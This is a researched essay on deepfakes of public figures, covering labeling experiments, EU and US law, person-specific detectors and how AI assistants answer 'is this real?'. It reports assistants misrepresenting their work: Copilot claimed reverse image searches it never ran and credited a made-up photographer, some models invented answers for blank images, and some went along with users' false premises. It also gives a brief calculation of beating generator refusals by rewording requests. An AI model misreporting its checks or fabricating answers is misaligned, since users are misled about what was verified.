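Other researchers have asked whether a label changes how people see the face itself. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) showed 30 people portraits of strangers with angry, neutral or smiling expressions. The word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared before each face, but all the portraits were genuine photographs, so any difference between the two labels had to come from what participants believed. Participants rated each expression from 1 (very negative) to 101 (very positive).

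Smiles marked "FAKE" scored 73.1, compared with 75.0 for those marked "REAL", and participants took about 77 milliseconds longer to rate the supposedly fake ones. The label made no significant difference for angry faces. Eiserbeck and colleagues infer that people discount a friendly expression more readily than a threatening one, and warn that labelling a hostile image may not protect people from its effect.

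That would matter for deepfakes of public figures, which often aim to make the person look bad, but the evidence is slim. The smile effect is less than two points on a hundred-point scale. Participants' brain signals, recorded with scalp electrodes (EEG), differed between smiling and neutral faces under only one of the two labels, but a direct test of whether the label changed that difference found no significant effect.

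In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed another 30 people 120 AI faces and 120 real ones. Each face had either no label or one reading "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". Some labels were wrong, so the effect of the label could be separated from that of the face. Real and AI faces produced nearly identical brain responses. Labels seemed to increase an early response linked to attention, and wrong labels seemed to increase a later one linked to reconsidering, but the plausible range for each effect includes zero.

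The eye-tracking results are firmer. People's glances at labelled faces were about 5% shorter, and they made slightly more glances at labelled AI faces. Total viewing time stayed about the same. A label therefore seems to make people look around an image more, which could help them find a flaw, but the researchers didn't measure trust or whether people believed anything about the person. They also chose AI faces that earlier viewers had recognised as artificial, so a label might have more effect on a face that looks entirely real.

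In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured trust. In December 2023, 817 American adults each rated three professional-looking portraits. Half saw AI portraits made from photographs of real models, and the others saw real photographs of the same models. The caption credited either an AI tool or a photography agency, regardless of how the portrait was made.

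The AI caption lowered ratings of the picture's quality by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. On average, it did not reliably change how trustworthy or attractive the person seemed. The estimate for trust was −0.05 on a nine-point scale, and the experiment could have detected a change of about 0.3. Participants who said they knew little about AI also rated the person lower, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

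Like Pelosi's and Buma's viewers, these participants separated the picture from the person, but this time doing so protected the person shown. They also had good reason to think the face was accurate, because they had read in the AI caption that the tool had worked from real photographs.

Beliefs about an image's origin can also hurt people who publish genuine photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic. People who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was authentic. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the image's origin. Because the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, some of the gap may reflect readers'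 existing distrust of the outlet.

### What viewers conclude from a missing label

Suppose that 20% of the images in a feed are fake and that half of the fakes carry a label. Out of 1,000 images, 200 are fake and 100 of those have a label. Of the 900 images without one, 100 are fake, or 11%. A missing label should therefore make viewers slightly more trusting, and their trust is misplaced for the 100 fakes that remain. In general,

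chance that an unlabelled image is fake = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

where p is the chance that the image is fake before the viewer looks for a label, and c is the share of fakes that carry one.

| Share of fakes with a label | Expected scene (20% chance of being fake) | Surprising scene (80% chance of being fake) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| Half | 11% | 67% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 3.8% |

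Labelling only some fakes gives the most protection to unlabelled fakes that people find plausible. When half of all fakes are labelled, a viewer is 89% sure that an unlabelled picture of an expected scene is real, but still doubts an unlabelled picture of a surprising one.

The calculation also assumes that labels cover all kinds of fakes equally, which is unlikely. Suppose 150 of the 200 fakes are harmless illustrations, 50 are deepfakes meant to deceive, and all 100 labels are on the harmless ones. The deceptive images then make up 50 of the 900 images without a label, or 5.6%, compared with 5% of the whole feed. A missing label is then very slight evidence that an image is deceptive, although viewers would probably take it as reassurance.

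In experiments reported in *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. MIT News reports that 6,739 Americans took part, and that "Verified" tags on the true stories removed this effect.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Seeing AI labels on some posts made the images on unlabeled posts seem more authentic. Labels on AI images also made people less likely to believe and share the posts, even when the claims in them were true, apparently because viewers took "made with AI" to mean "false".

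In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants who saw labels on AI images became more likely to believe misleading posts that used ordinary photographs. Those photographs correctly had no AI label, but viewers seem to have taken its absence as support for the caption, confusing how a picture was made with whether its message is true. About half of the participants also had the impression that some human-made images were wrongly labeled, although every label they had seen was correct.

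The findings are mixed. Spearing and colleagues cite other studies in which warnings about AI content lowered trust in both true and false information. Warnings could make people more suspicious in general while missing labels make them less suspicious of particular posts. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how many labels people see.

The success of the "Verified" tags suggests marking genuine photographs as well as fakes, and camera records could mark the genuine ones. If half of all real photographs reached viewers with a record and half of all fakes with a label, real and fake images would be equally likely to arrive unmarked, so the lack of a mark would not change a viewer's confidence. The Biden experiment went further by labelling every clip.

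But a mark of authenticity may not make viewers rate an image more highly. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an article written by an AI system, summarises an experiment in which 276 people looked at product pages. A "human-generated" watermark did not change their ratings, while an "AI-generated" one made the picture of a power bank seem less authentic.

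### What Article 50 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these signals a legal duty. Article 50 requires companies that provide image, audio, video or text generators to mark the output in a form that software can read, such as a watermark or signed record, so that others can detect its origin. The article also covers "deployers", the people and organisations that use such systems. A deployer who creates a deepfake "shall disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in Clark and Lewandowsky). The disclosure must be clear, and viewers must get it by the time they first see or hear the content.

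The Act defines a deepfake more broadly than most of the experiments do. Its definition covers AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An obviously artistic or satirical work needs only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. The law also exempts some uses in criminal investigations.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. A European Commission proposal of November 2025 would have given generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, but it would not have delayed the duty to disclose deepfakes. According to Pipeline Mag, the Commission also warns that showing a disclosure icon does not by itself prove compliance.

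Article 50 will not bring coverage close to 100%, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as many of those who post fakes of celebrities do. Article 50 also places no duty on social networks to label what their users upload. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks.

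Honest publishers may also have a reason not to disclose that content is AI-generated. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label such content under EU law, cites studies in which engagement fell once a post carried an AI label, and notes that this could discourage disclosure. Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine should influence generator companies and advertisers more than people who use anonymous accounts to deceive.

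## Asking an AI assistant whether a picture is real

A viewer who finds no label on a picture can ask a general AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok whether it is real. On X, users can tag Grok under any post. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that "is this true" was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months on X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival assistant, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. The count includes written claims as well as pictures.

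Some of these users might otherwise have relied on each other. Indicator describes a study of Community Notes, the system through which X users correct posts. In the three months after Grok's launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than the earlier trend predicted.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone uploads the White House toast picture and asks, "Is this real?" The model processes the picture, the question and any caption together. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) explains that developers train the visual part of such models mainly to recognise what a picture shows, so it is insensitive to the faint traces that image generators leave. The model can therefore recognise Trump and Xi but miss the noise patterns that purpose-built detectors analyse.

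The assistant may then search the web. In August 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven assistants on ten genuine news photographs. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that they usually described the photograph in words and searched for those words, which can fit many pictures. A reverse image search looks for copies of the picture instead. ChatGPT mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because both had a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok said a photograph of a flood in Valencia showed Venice, because a T-shirt in it read "Venice Beach". Only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer right.

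Searching by description is especially risky when a fake resembles a real event. A description of the toast picture would lead to reports of the real state dinner, which show that the dinner took place but not that anyone photographed this toast. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found a similar mistake when they tested assistants for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. When they uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, that showed an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it.

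Some assistants can also check for a watermark. Google's Gemini app can check for SynthID, and it recognised all five images in NewsGuard's test that came from Google's generator Nano Banana Pro, even without their visible marks. But a model does not detect the watermark just by looking at the picture. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) found that Gemini was about 10% less accurate on images with SynthID than on images without it, perhaps because embedding the watermark hides some visible flaws.

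In October 2025 a picture circulated that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal, walking in Portugal. Nobody knew where he was, so a picture of him abroad was easy to believe. When people asked AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, it called the picture authentic. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), in *AI's blind spot*, report that the news agency AFP traced the picture to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's own Nano Banana. AI Mode evidently either did not check for a watermark or missed it. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, needed only a reverse image search to trace the picture to a Facebook group where AI enthusiasts share their prompts.

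The assistant's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot listed reverse image searches and other checks it had not run, then credited a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith" in Moscow. Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 one-sentence explanations from 19 models that judged the study's portraits. When a model cited overly smooth skin, its accuracy was 24 points above average on AI portraits but 78 points below average on real photographs. Models that answered "AI" tended to describe the skin as too smooth, whether or not it was. People may do the same, as some of Pelosi's viewers perhaps did when they blamed the footage for an odd message. But 49% of the human participants said they relied on intuition, while the models' explanations almost never expressed doubt.

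### How expectations affect the answer

Users can pass on their expectations through the question. "Why was Musk drinking with Xi?" assumes that the picture is genuine, and models have some tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested models and people on videos, each paired with a false statement written as if by someone who had studied the video carefully. People rejected the statement 89.6% of the time in one set of clips and 94.5% in another, far more often than any of the models.

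A caption can have a similar effect. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, gave six models 499 pictures of odd scenes and asked questions whose usual answer was wrong for that picture. In some versions of the test, a false sentence supported the usual answer. GPT-5.1 got 26.3% right from the picture alone and 7.9% with the false sentence, even though it was told to give priority to the picture. It got 84.2% right when it described the picture before seeing the sentence and then weighed the two.

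The effect depends on the model being asked and on the source of the false sentence. Gemini 2.5 did better with the false sentence (66.7%) than without it (56.3%). On a smaller set of pictures with false sentences from a different model, GPT-5.1 got 68% right. Still, five of the six models did better when they described the picture first. Users could likewise upload a picture without its caption, ask what it shows, and only then ask about the claim.

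Some models answer questions about a picture even when it is blank. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested nine models with blanks in place of the pictures. In 28.1% of cases the model detected that the picture was missing but still made up an answer. Larger models from the same generation did this more often, but the newest generation almost never did.

Even without a caption, Lai and Huang's models got only 8.6% to 56.3% of the odd scenes right, because they tended to answer with what is usual. Models may also expect a particular person. When the Tow Center showed the assistants a photograph of Pope Leo in the Vatican, most of them identified him as an earlier pope, often Francis. CJR suggests this may be because many more pictures of his predecessors are available. GPT-5 called a Reuters photographer's genuine picture of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because it had found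 no published copy and reasoned that news agencies would have published such a striking scene. The same argument correctly exposed the toast picture, but it works only if the search can find a published photograph.

None of these tests compared fakes that fit a person's character with fakes that don't, so they don't show whether assistants, like people, more readily accept the ones that fit.

Early false reports online can also mislead the assistant. Starting in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was checking, just before publishing each article and again afterwards. When asked about Prince William, one Gemini model added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. After Full Fact published its checks, every model that had called a fake picture of a Ryanair window real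 corrected itself, but two Gemini models still said an AI image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Grok cited professional fact-checkers more often when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026) counted Grok replies that named Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, and found three on the day before the attack, 147 on the day itself and 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April. These counts show that Grok used the checks, but not how often its answers were right. ASL19 also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, which can keep assistants from finding their corrections.

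### How often the answers are right

For NewsGuard's test in January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl made 20 Sora videos that promoted false claims and removed Sora's visible logo from a copy of each. They asked AI assistants about every video twice, first "is this real" and then "is this AI-generated", and counted an answer as a failure if the assistant called the video real or declined to judge.

| Assistant, January 2026 | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo | Admitted it could not detect AI content |
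|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

Grok mistook one video with the Sora logo for a report by "Sora News", which does not exist. An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated.

The test included no genuine videos, so it can't show how often the assistants would wrongly call one fake. But it does show that viewers should take little reassurance from the answer "real". Suppose that Gemini calls every genuine video real and that its failures, on 77.5% of the fake videos, were all answers of "real". The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.775, or about 1.3, so a viewer who was 80% confident that a video was genuine should be 84% confident after Gemini calls it real. Under the same assumptions, the same answer from Grok should raise the viewer's confidence only to 81%.

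Full Fact's trial found 39 major errors in its first five months. Full Fact does not report how many answers it checked, so the error rate can't be calculated. Two of the errors involved fakes that showed politicians doing ordinary things. In one, Grok said an edited picture of the British politician Andy Burnham running was genuine. In the other, it said the same of an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer responding to criticism of his government.

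Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Full Fact's corrections were already online by then, so the retest could not show what users would have learned on the first day. OpenAI pointed out that some of the questions contained links to posts rather than the pictures themselves. A model that can't open the link may never see the picture.

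In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can use directly came close to the human level, so the version on X may have been weaker than the model behind it. Across all the posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, the two agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false.

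Newer models can do far better on some pictures. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models the portraits that human participants had judged, along with four labelled examples. The best of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 only matched people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made, so its overall score was only 88.6%. Its d′, which measures the ability to tell real from AI-made separately from any bias towards one answer, was 3.41, against about 2.3 for people in their twenties.

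In the paper's title, Kim and colleagues criticize the models' calibration, by which they mainly mean the balance between suspicion and trust. Researchers usually use the word for how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, and the July models did much better on that measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, whereas one older model's was 29 points too high. But when Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different examples, the 19 models changed their verdict at least once on about a quarter of the images. Some of the real photographs may also have been in the models' training data, which could have raised their scores.

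Official-looking pictures are harder to judge. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 synthetic notices, news pages, receipts and screenshots, and 450 real ones. Models often treated an official look as evidence that an image was real. One judged a fake notice about a postponed exam to be real, citing its consistent lettering and paper texture. Human annotators caught 63% of the fakes but wrongly labeled 27% of the real images as fake.

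The table shows how confident a viewer should be that a picture is real after each possible answer, if they were 80% confident before asking. The figures are based on the models' error rates in the two tests.

| Model | Pictures | Fakes called AI | Real pictures called AI | Confidence after "real" | Confidence after "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Portraits | 87% | 1 of 66 | 97% | 7% |
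| Claude Fable 5 | Portraits | 100% | 15 of 66 | Close to 100% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Portraits | 96% | 45 of 66 | 97% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official-looking | 69.5% | 4.0% | 93% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Official-looking | 12.7% | 0.4% | 82% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | Official-looking | 11.5% | 2.4% | 82% | 45% |
| Grok 4.3 | Official-looking | 16.7% | 15.3% | 80% | 79% |

An "AI" answer from GPT-5.6 Sol should change the mind of someone who found the portrait plausible, while the same answer from Claude Opus 4.8 should barely affect them. Users cannot tell from the answer itself which kind of model gave it. The tested portraits showed strangers and came from July 2025 generators, so the scores may not apply to a new fake of a politician.

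Assistants do better when they can check a claim against written sources. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard asked six assistants 30 questions in mid-July 2026 about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. The assistants debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

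These questions contained no pictures, and the stories had already circulated long enough for NewsGuard to refute them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that assistants make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce, as they usually are in the first hours after a new fake appears. Even a correct warning can be easy to miss, as when Meta AI repeated one false story as fact and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph.

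NPR and NewsGuard tested the consumer versions of the assistants available at the time, and companies update these often. The newest models in the picture tests came out in July 2026, so later ones may do better.

### Politics and the name of the chatbot

Even a correct answer helps only if the reader accepts it. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that their beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. But participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

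By contrast, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found that a chatbot's politics made little difference. In the study, 705 Americans checked political headlines with left- and right-leaning chatbots built from GPT-5.1, each limited to news outlets on its own side but told to cite fact-checkers where possible. When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust in the headline fell by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, however far the chatbot's politics seemed from the participant's own. Perhaps people react more strongly to Grok because they know its name and owner, whereas these chatbots had no public reputation.

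Participants also followed wrong answers. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, slightly more than when it correctly rejected a false one. When it wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.27 in the second. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, by contrast, people often kept their first answer when the AI contradicted it. The difference may arise because an assistant that explains itself and cites sources is more persuasive than a bare verdict, or because people know less about a headline than about something they can see.

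He and colleagues also report that participants' trust fell less for false headlines that suited their politics. If so, assistants would be less effective against falsehoods the user wants to believe. But this finding is uncertain because the published coefficient has the opposite sign, which implies that trust fell less for headlines far from participants' politics.

The chatbots in this experiment were right about 80% to 91% of the time. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) used an older ChatGPT, which labelled only 15% of true headlines as true, according to He and colleagues. Its checks did not reliably improve people's judgement.

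### Talking someone out of a belief

An assistant can also answer objections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, although many people assume that such beliefs resist evidence.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether talking with a chatbot also works on political misconceptions. They asked Americans about six economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each of the 2,144 participants then discussed one of their own misconceptions with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. Among participants told nothing about the chatbot beforehand, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4% reversed their view.

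Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, next to a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, 28% less than without the warning, and 22.1% reversed their view. They also wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side rather than ignoring the chatbot. The warning had about the same effect on Democrats and Republicans. Politicians who call a chatbot biased can weaken its corrections, though it still persuaded many people.

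In their experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed the model to argue for the economists' view, whereas an assistant asked whether a picture is real has no such instruction and may go along with what the user suggests. They measured beliefs right after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the change lasted.

A label only tells the viewer to disregard one video, but an assistant could ask what else the belief rests on and examine that evidence too. The conversation can also strengthen the belief. He and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues in which chatbots were as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it.

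## Protecting well-known people

Labels, detectors and assistants help viewers who have already come across a fake. Other protections act earlier, when someone asks a generator for the picture, or act on behalf of the person shown. Unlike viewers, that person doesn't have to rely on plausibility to judge the picture. Elon Musk knows whether he raised a glass with Xi Jinping, however plausible the picture of the toast looks.

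### What generators refuse to draw

OpenAI has tried both opt-out and consent rules for images of real people. When it built a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out. Its video app Sora 2, released that September, required consent from living people. Users recorded their own face and voice to confirm their identity, then chose who could put them in videos. The consent rule did not cover the dead, and in October 2025 OpenAI stopped Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos.

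An opt-out works better for a film star with an agent than for a town mayor who has never heard of it. A rule requiring consent protects both by default, but only within the tool that applies it.

Companies revise these rules often, and there is little systematic evidence of how consistently the tools follow them. Individual cases show large gaps in enforcement. ChatGPT drew all but a few of the celebrities that Kramer and colleagues requested. A web developer used Google's Nano Banana to make an image of the fugitive Elizaldy Co in Portugal. OpenAI's verification tool recognised a watermark in the toast picture, which includes the company's chief executive, so an OpenAI generator probably drew it. Citizen Digital's *AI Watch* describes the backlash in January 2026 after xAI's Grok generated explicit images of people without their consent.

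Fakes that fit a person's reputation are the hardest for filters to catch. A filter for nudity, violence or crime won't block a picture of a banquet or of a politician out running. Only a rule about whose face can be shown would block such a picture, and that rule would also block harmless illustrations and satire.

A forger also needs to succeed only once. If a tool refuses 90% of requests for images of a certain politician, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 wordings has an 88% chance of getting at least one image (1 − 0.9²⁰). People can also run generators with downloadable weights on their own computers, where no company can refuse the request.

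Minnesota has banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that 197 lawmakers voted for the ban and one against. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and a federal judge twice refused to suspend it, partly because the company had waited so long. Those refusals do not settle whether the law is constitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the tools but argues that the ban is so broad that it clearly violates the right to free speech.

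### Detectors that learn one person's habits

*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) models how particular politicians move when they talk, whereas general detectors look for traces left by a generator. Its subjects were Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren.

1. The researchers collect hours of genuine footage of one person and cut it into overlapping ten-second clips.
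2. In every frame, face-tracking software measures 20 things, such as how far the inner eyebrows are raised, how far the head tilts and how wide the mouth is open.
3. For each pair of measurements, a program calculates the correlation over the clip, which shows whether the two tend to rise and fall together. Twenty measurements make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 190 numbers.
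4. A learning program studies only the genuine clips and draws a boundary around the region where their lists fall.
5. When a new clip appears, the program makes the same list and checks whether it falls inside the boundary.

If a politician usually raises their eyebrows when they lift their head, the correlation between the two movements will be close to 1 in most genuine clips. In a face swap, the movements come from an actor, whose eyebrow and head movements may be unrelated. In a lip-sync fake, the head and eyebrow movements are the politician's own, but the new mouth movements don't match them.

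A person's habits of movement change with the setting, though. A president moves differently when reading to a camera than when answering a reporter off to one side, so a detection model trained only on formal addresses may misclassify a genuine interview as fake.

Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, reduced this problem by training their model on more than eight hours of authentic video from four settings and by adding gestures to the facial movements. They built the model after a deepfake appeared in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, seemed to admit defeat and surrender. They report that it can distinguish him from deepfake impostors. A later version added his voice.

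Such a model uses measurements to represent how a person is expected to move. Viewers make a similar comparison when they notice the wrong mannerisms in a face swap, but they also consider whether the words fit the person. The model compares only movement, so it should be as likely to flag a fake Nancy Pelosi calling for unity, which most viewers accepted, as one attacking her own party.

The model also doesn't help with a genuine clip under a false caption, and it can't judge a still image, such as the toast picture, because a still has no movement to measure.

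A five-minute speech contains 30 separate ten-second clips. If the program wrongly rejects 5% of genuine clips, and the errors are independent, it will reject at least one clip in 79% of genuine speeches of this length. A newsroom should therefore look at the pattern across the whole speech before it calls a video fake.

Later work has reduced the amount of footage needed. ID-Reveal, which Cozzolino and colleagues published in 2021, first learns from videos of many people how one person's facial movements differ from another's. It can then compare a suspect video with a few genuine ones of the person shown, so it can be used for people who have been filmed much less than a president, such as a member of parliament who gives occasional interviews.

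Published tests of these methods mostly used face swaps and lip-sync fakes from older generators. A newer generator trained on hours of a politician's speeches may reproduce his or her habits as well as the face, which would make the most-filmed people the easiest to imitate.

### Searching for a face

YouTube has built a search that looks for a person's likeness in AI-generated videos, so it can find a video even if no one suspects it is fake. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* compares the search to Content ID, the company's system for finding copies of copyrighted material.

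According to Net Influencer's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Government Officials, Journalists, and Political Candidates*, people enrol in YouTube's likeness detection by submitting a video selfie and a government photo ID, and approval can take up to five days. The system scans newly uploaded videos for matching faces and lists the matches on a private dashboard, where the person can request removal. YouTube considers the context, including whether the video is parody or satire, before removing it.

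YouTube's likeness detection tool began with the platform's own creators in 2025. In March 2026 YouTube opened it to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) quotes Leslie Miller, a YouTube vice president, as saying that the risks of impersonation are "particularly high for those in the civic space". A month later, YouTube extended the tool to celebrities and their agents, whether or not they have a channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). TechYes reports that YouTube has since opened it to everyone over 18.

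This is one of the better protections against a fake that fits someone's reputation, because viewers who believe the video won't report it, while the person shown can recognise it as false at once. But that person has to enrol first. A candidate who discovers a fake three days before an election and then applies might not be approved until two days after the vote.

eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that YouTube has described removals through the tool as "very small". This could mean that harmful fakes are rare on YouTube, few people have enrolled, the search misses many fakes, or people don't mind most of what it finds. To show which is true, YouTube would have to publish the numbers of enrolments, matches and refused requests.

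The tool searches for faces on only one platform, so it can't catch a voice clip on WhatsApp or a picture on X, where the toast picture appeared. Someone could also use it to suppress genuine footage by claiming that the footage is synthetic. Reviewers judge such claims using much the same evidence as other viewers, including detectors that often do poorly on video.

### The right to control one's likeness

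The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images, authentic or synthetic, published without the consent of the person shown. Knowingly publishing them became a crime when the president signed the law on 19 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Platforms' duties began a year later. A platform must remove an image and its known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces these duties.

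The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation and has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports a separate criminal action in June.

The Act does not cover a fake of a politician taking a bribe or a billionaire at a banquet. It covers intimate fakes whether or not anyone believes them, which is appropriate because they can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are synthetic. But the 48-hour limit gives platforms a reason to remove images before checking them, and civil-liberties groups have warned that people could use false requests to take down lawful posts.

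The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, would go much further by giving everyone a property right in digital replicas of their own voice and likeness. The bill defines a replica as a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a certain individual. A representation counts only if the person did not appear in the original or if someone altered the "fundamental character" of that appearance. Anyone who knowingly published such a replica without permission could face a lawsuit. Platforms would avoid liability if they removed the replica after a notice, along with later uploads that matched its digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one specific file.

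The toast picture seems to meet this definition for each of the eleven people in it. They would not need to prove that anyone believed the picture or thought worse of them.

Unlike defamation law, which protects reputation, a right over one's likeness does not depend on having a good name. Some American courts have treated people with very bad reputations as "libel-proof", reasoning that one more false statement can't make anyone think worse of them. A senator whom everyone already considers corrupt might therefore struggle to win defamation damages for a fake image of them taking a bribe, the kind of fake that viewers would most readily believe.

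The bill as introduced exempts genuine news reports, documentaries that do not pass off the replica as authentic, and good-faith commentary, satire and parody. The person who posted the toast picture might say it was a comment on inequality. A court would have to decide whether a realistic picture with no sign that it is invented counts as commentary.

General image generators would also escape liability, because the bill as introduced covers only products mainly designed, sold or useful for copying specific people without permission. A forger may also find it easy to evade a fingerprint by asking a generator for the same scene again.

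The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June but replaced its text (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, and the new version keeps exclusions for speech and lets uploaders contest a removal (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on 30 September, so the United States still has no general federal right of this kind.

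Denmark is close to adopting a ban on sharing AI copies of people. Its government introduced a bill on 8 October 2026, after missing an earlier target of July. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the new year. Someone had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent.

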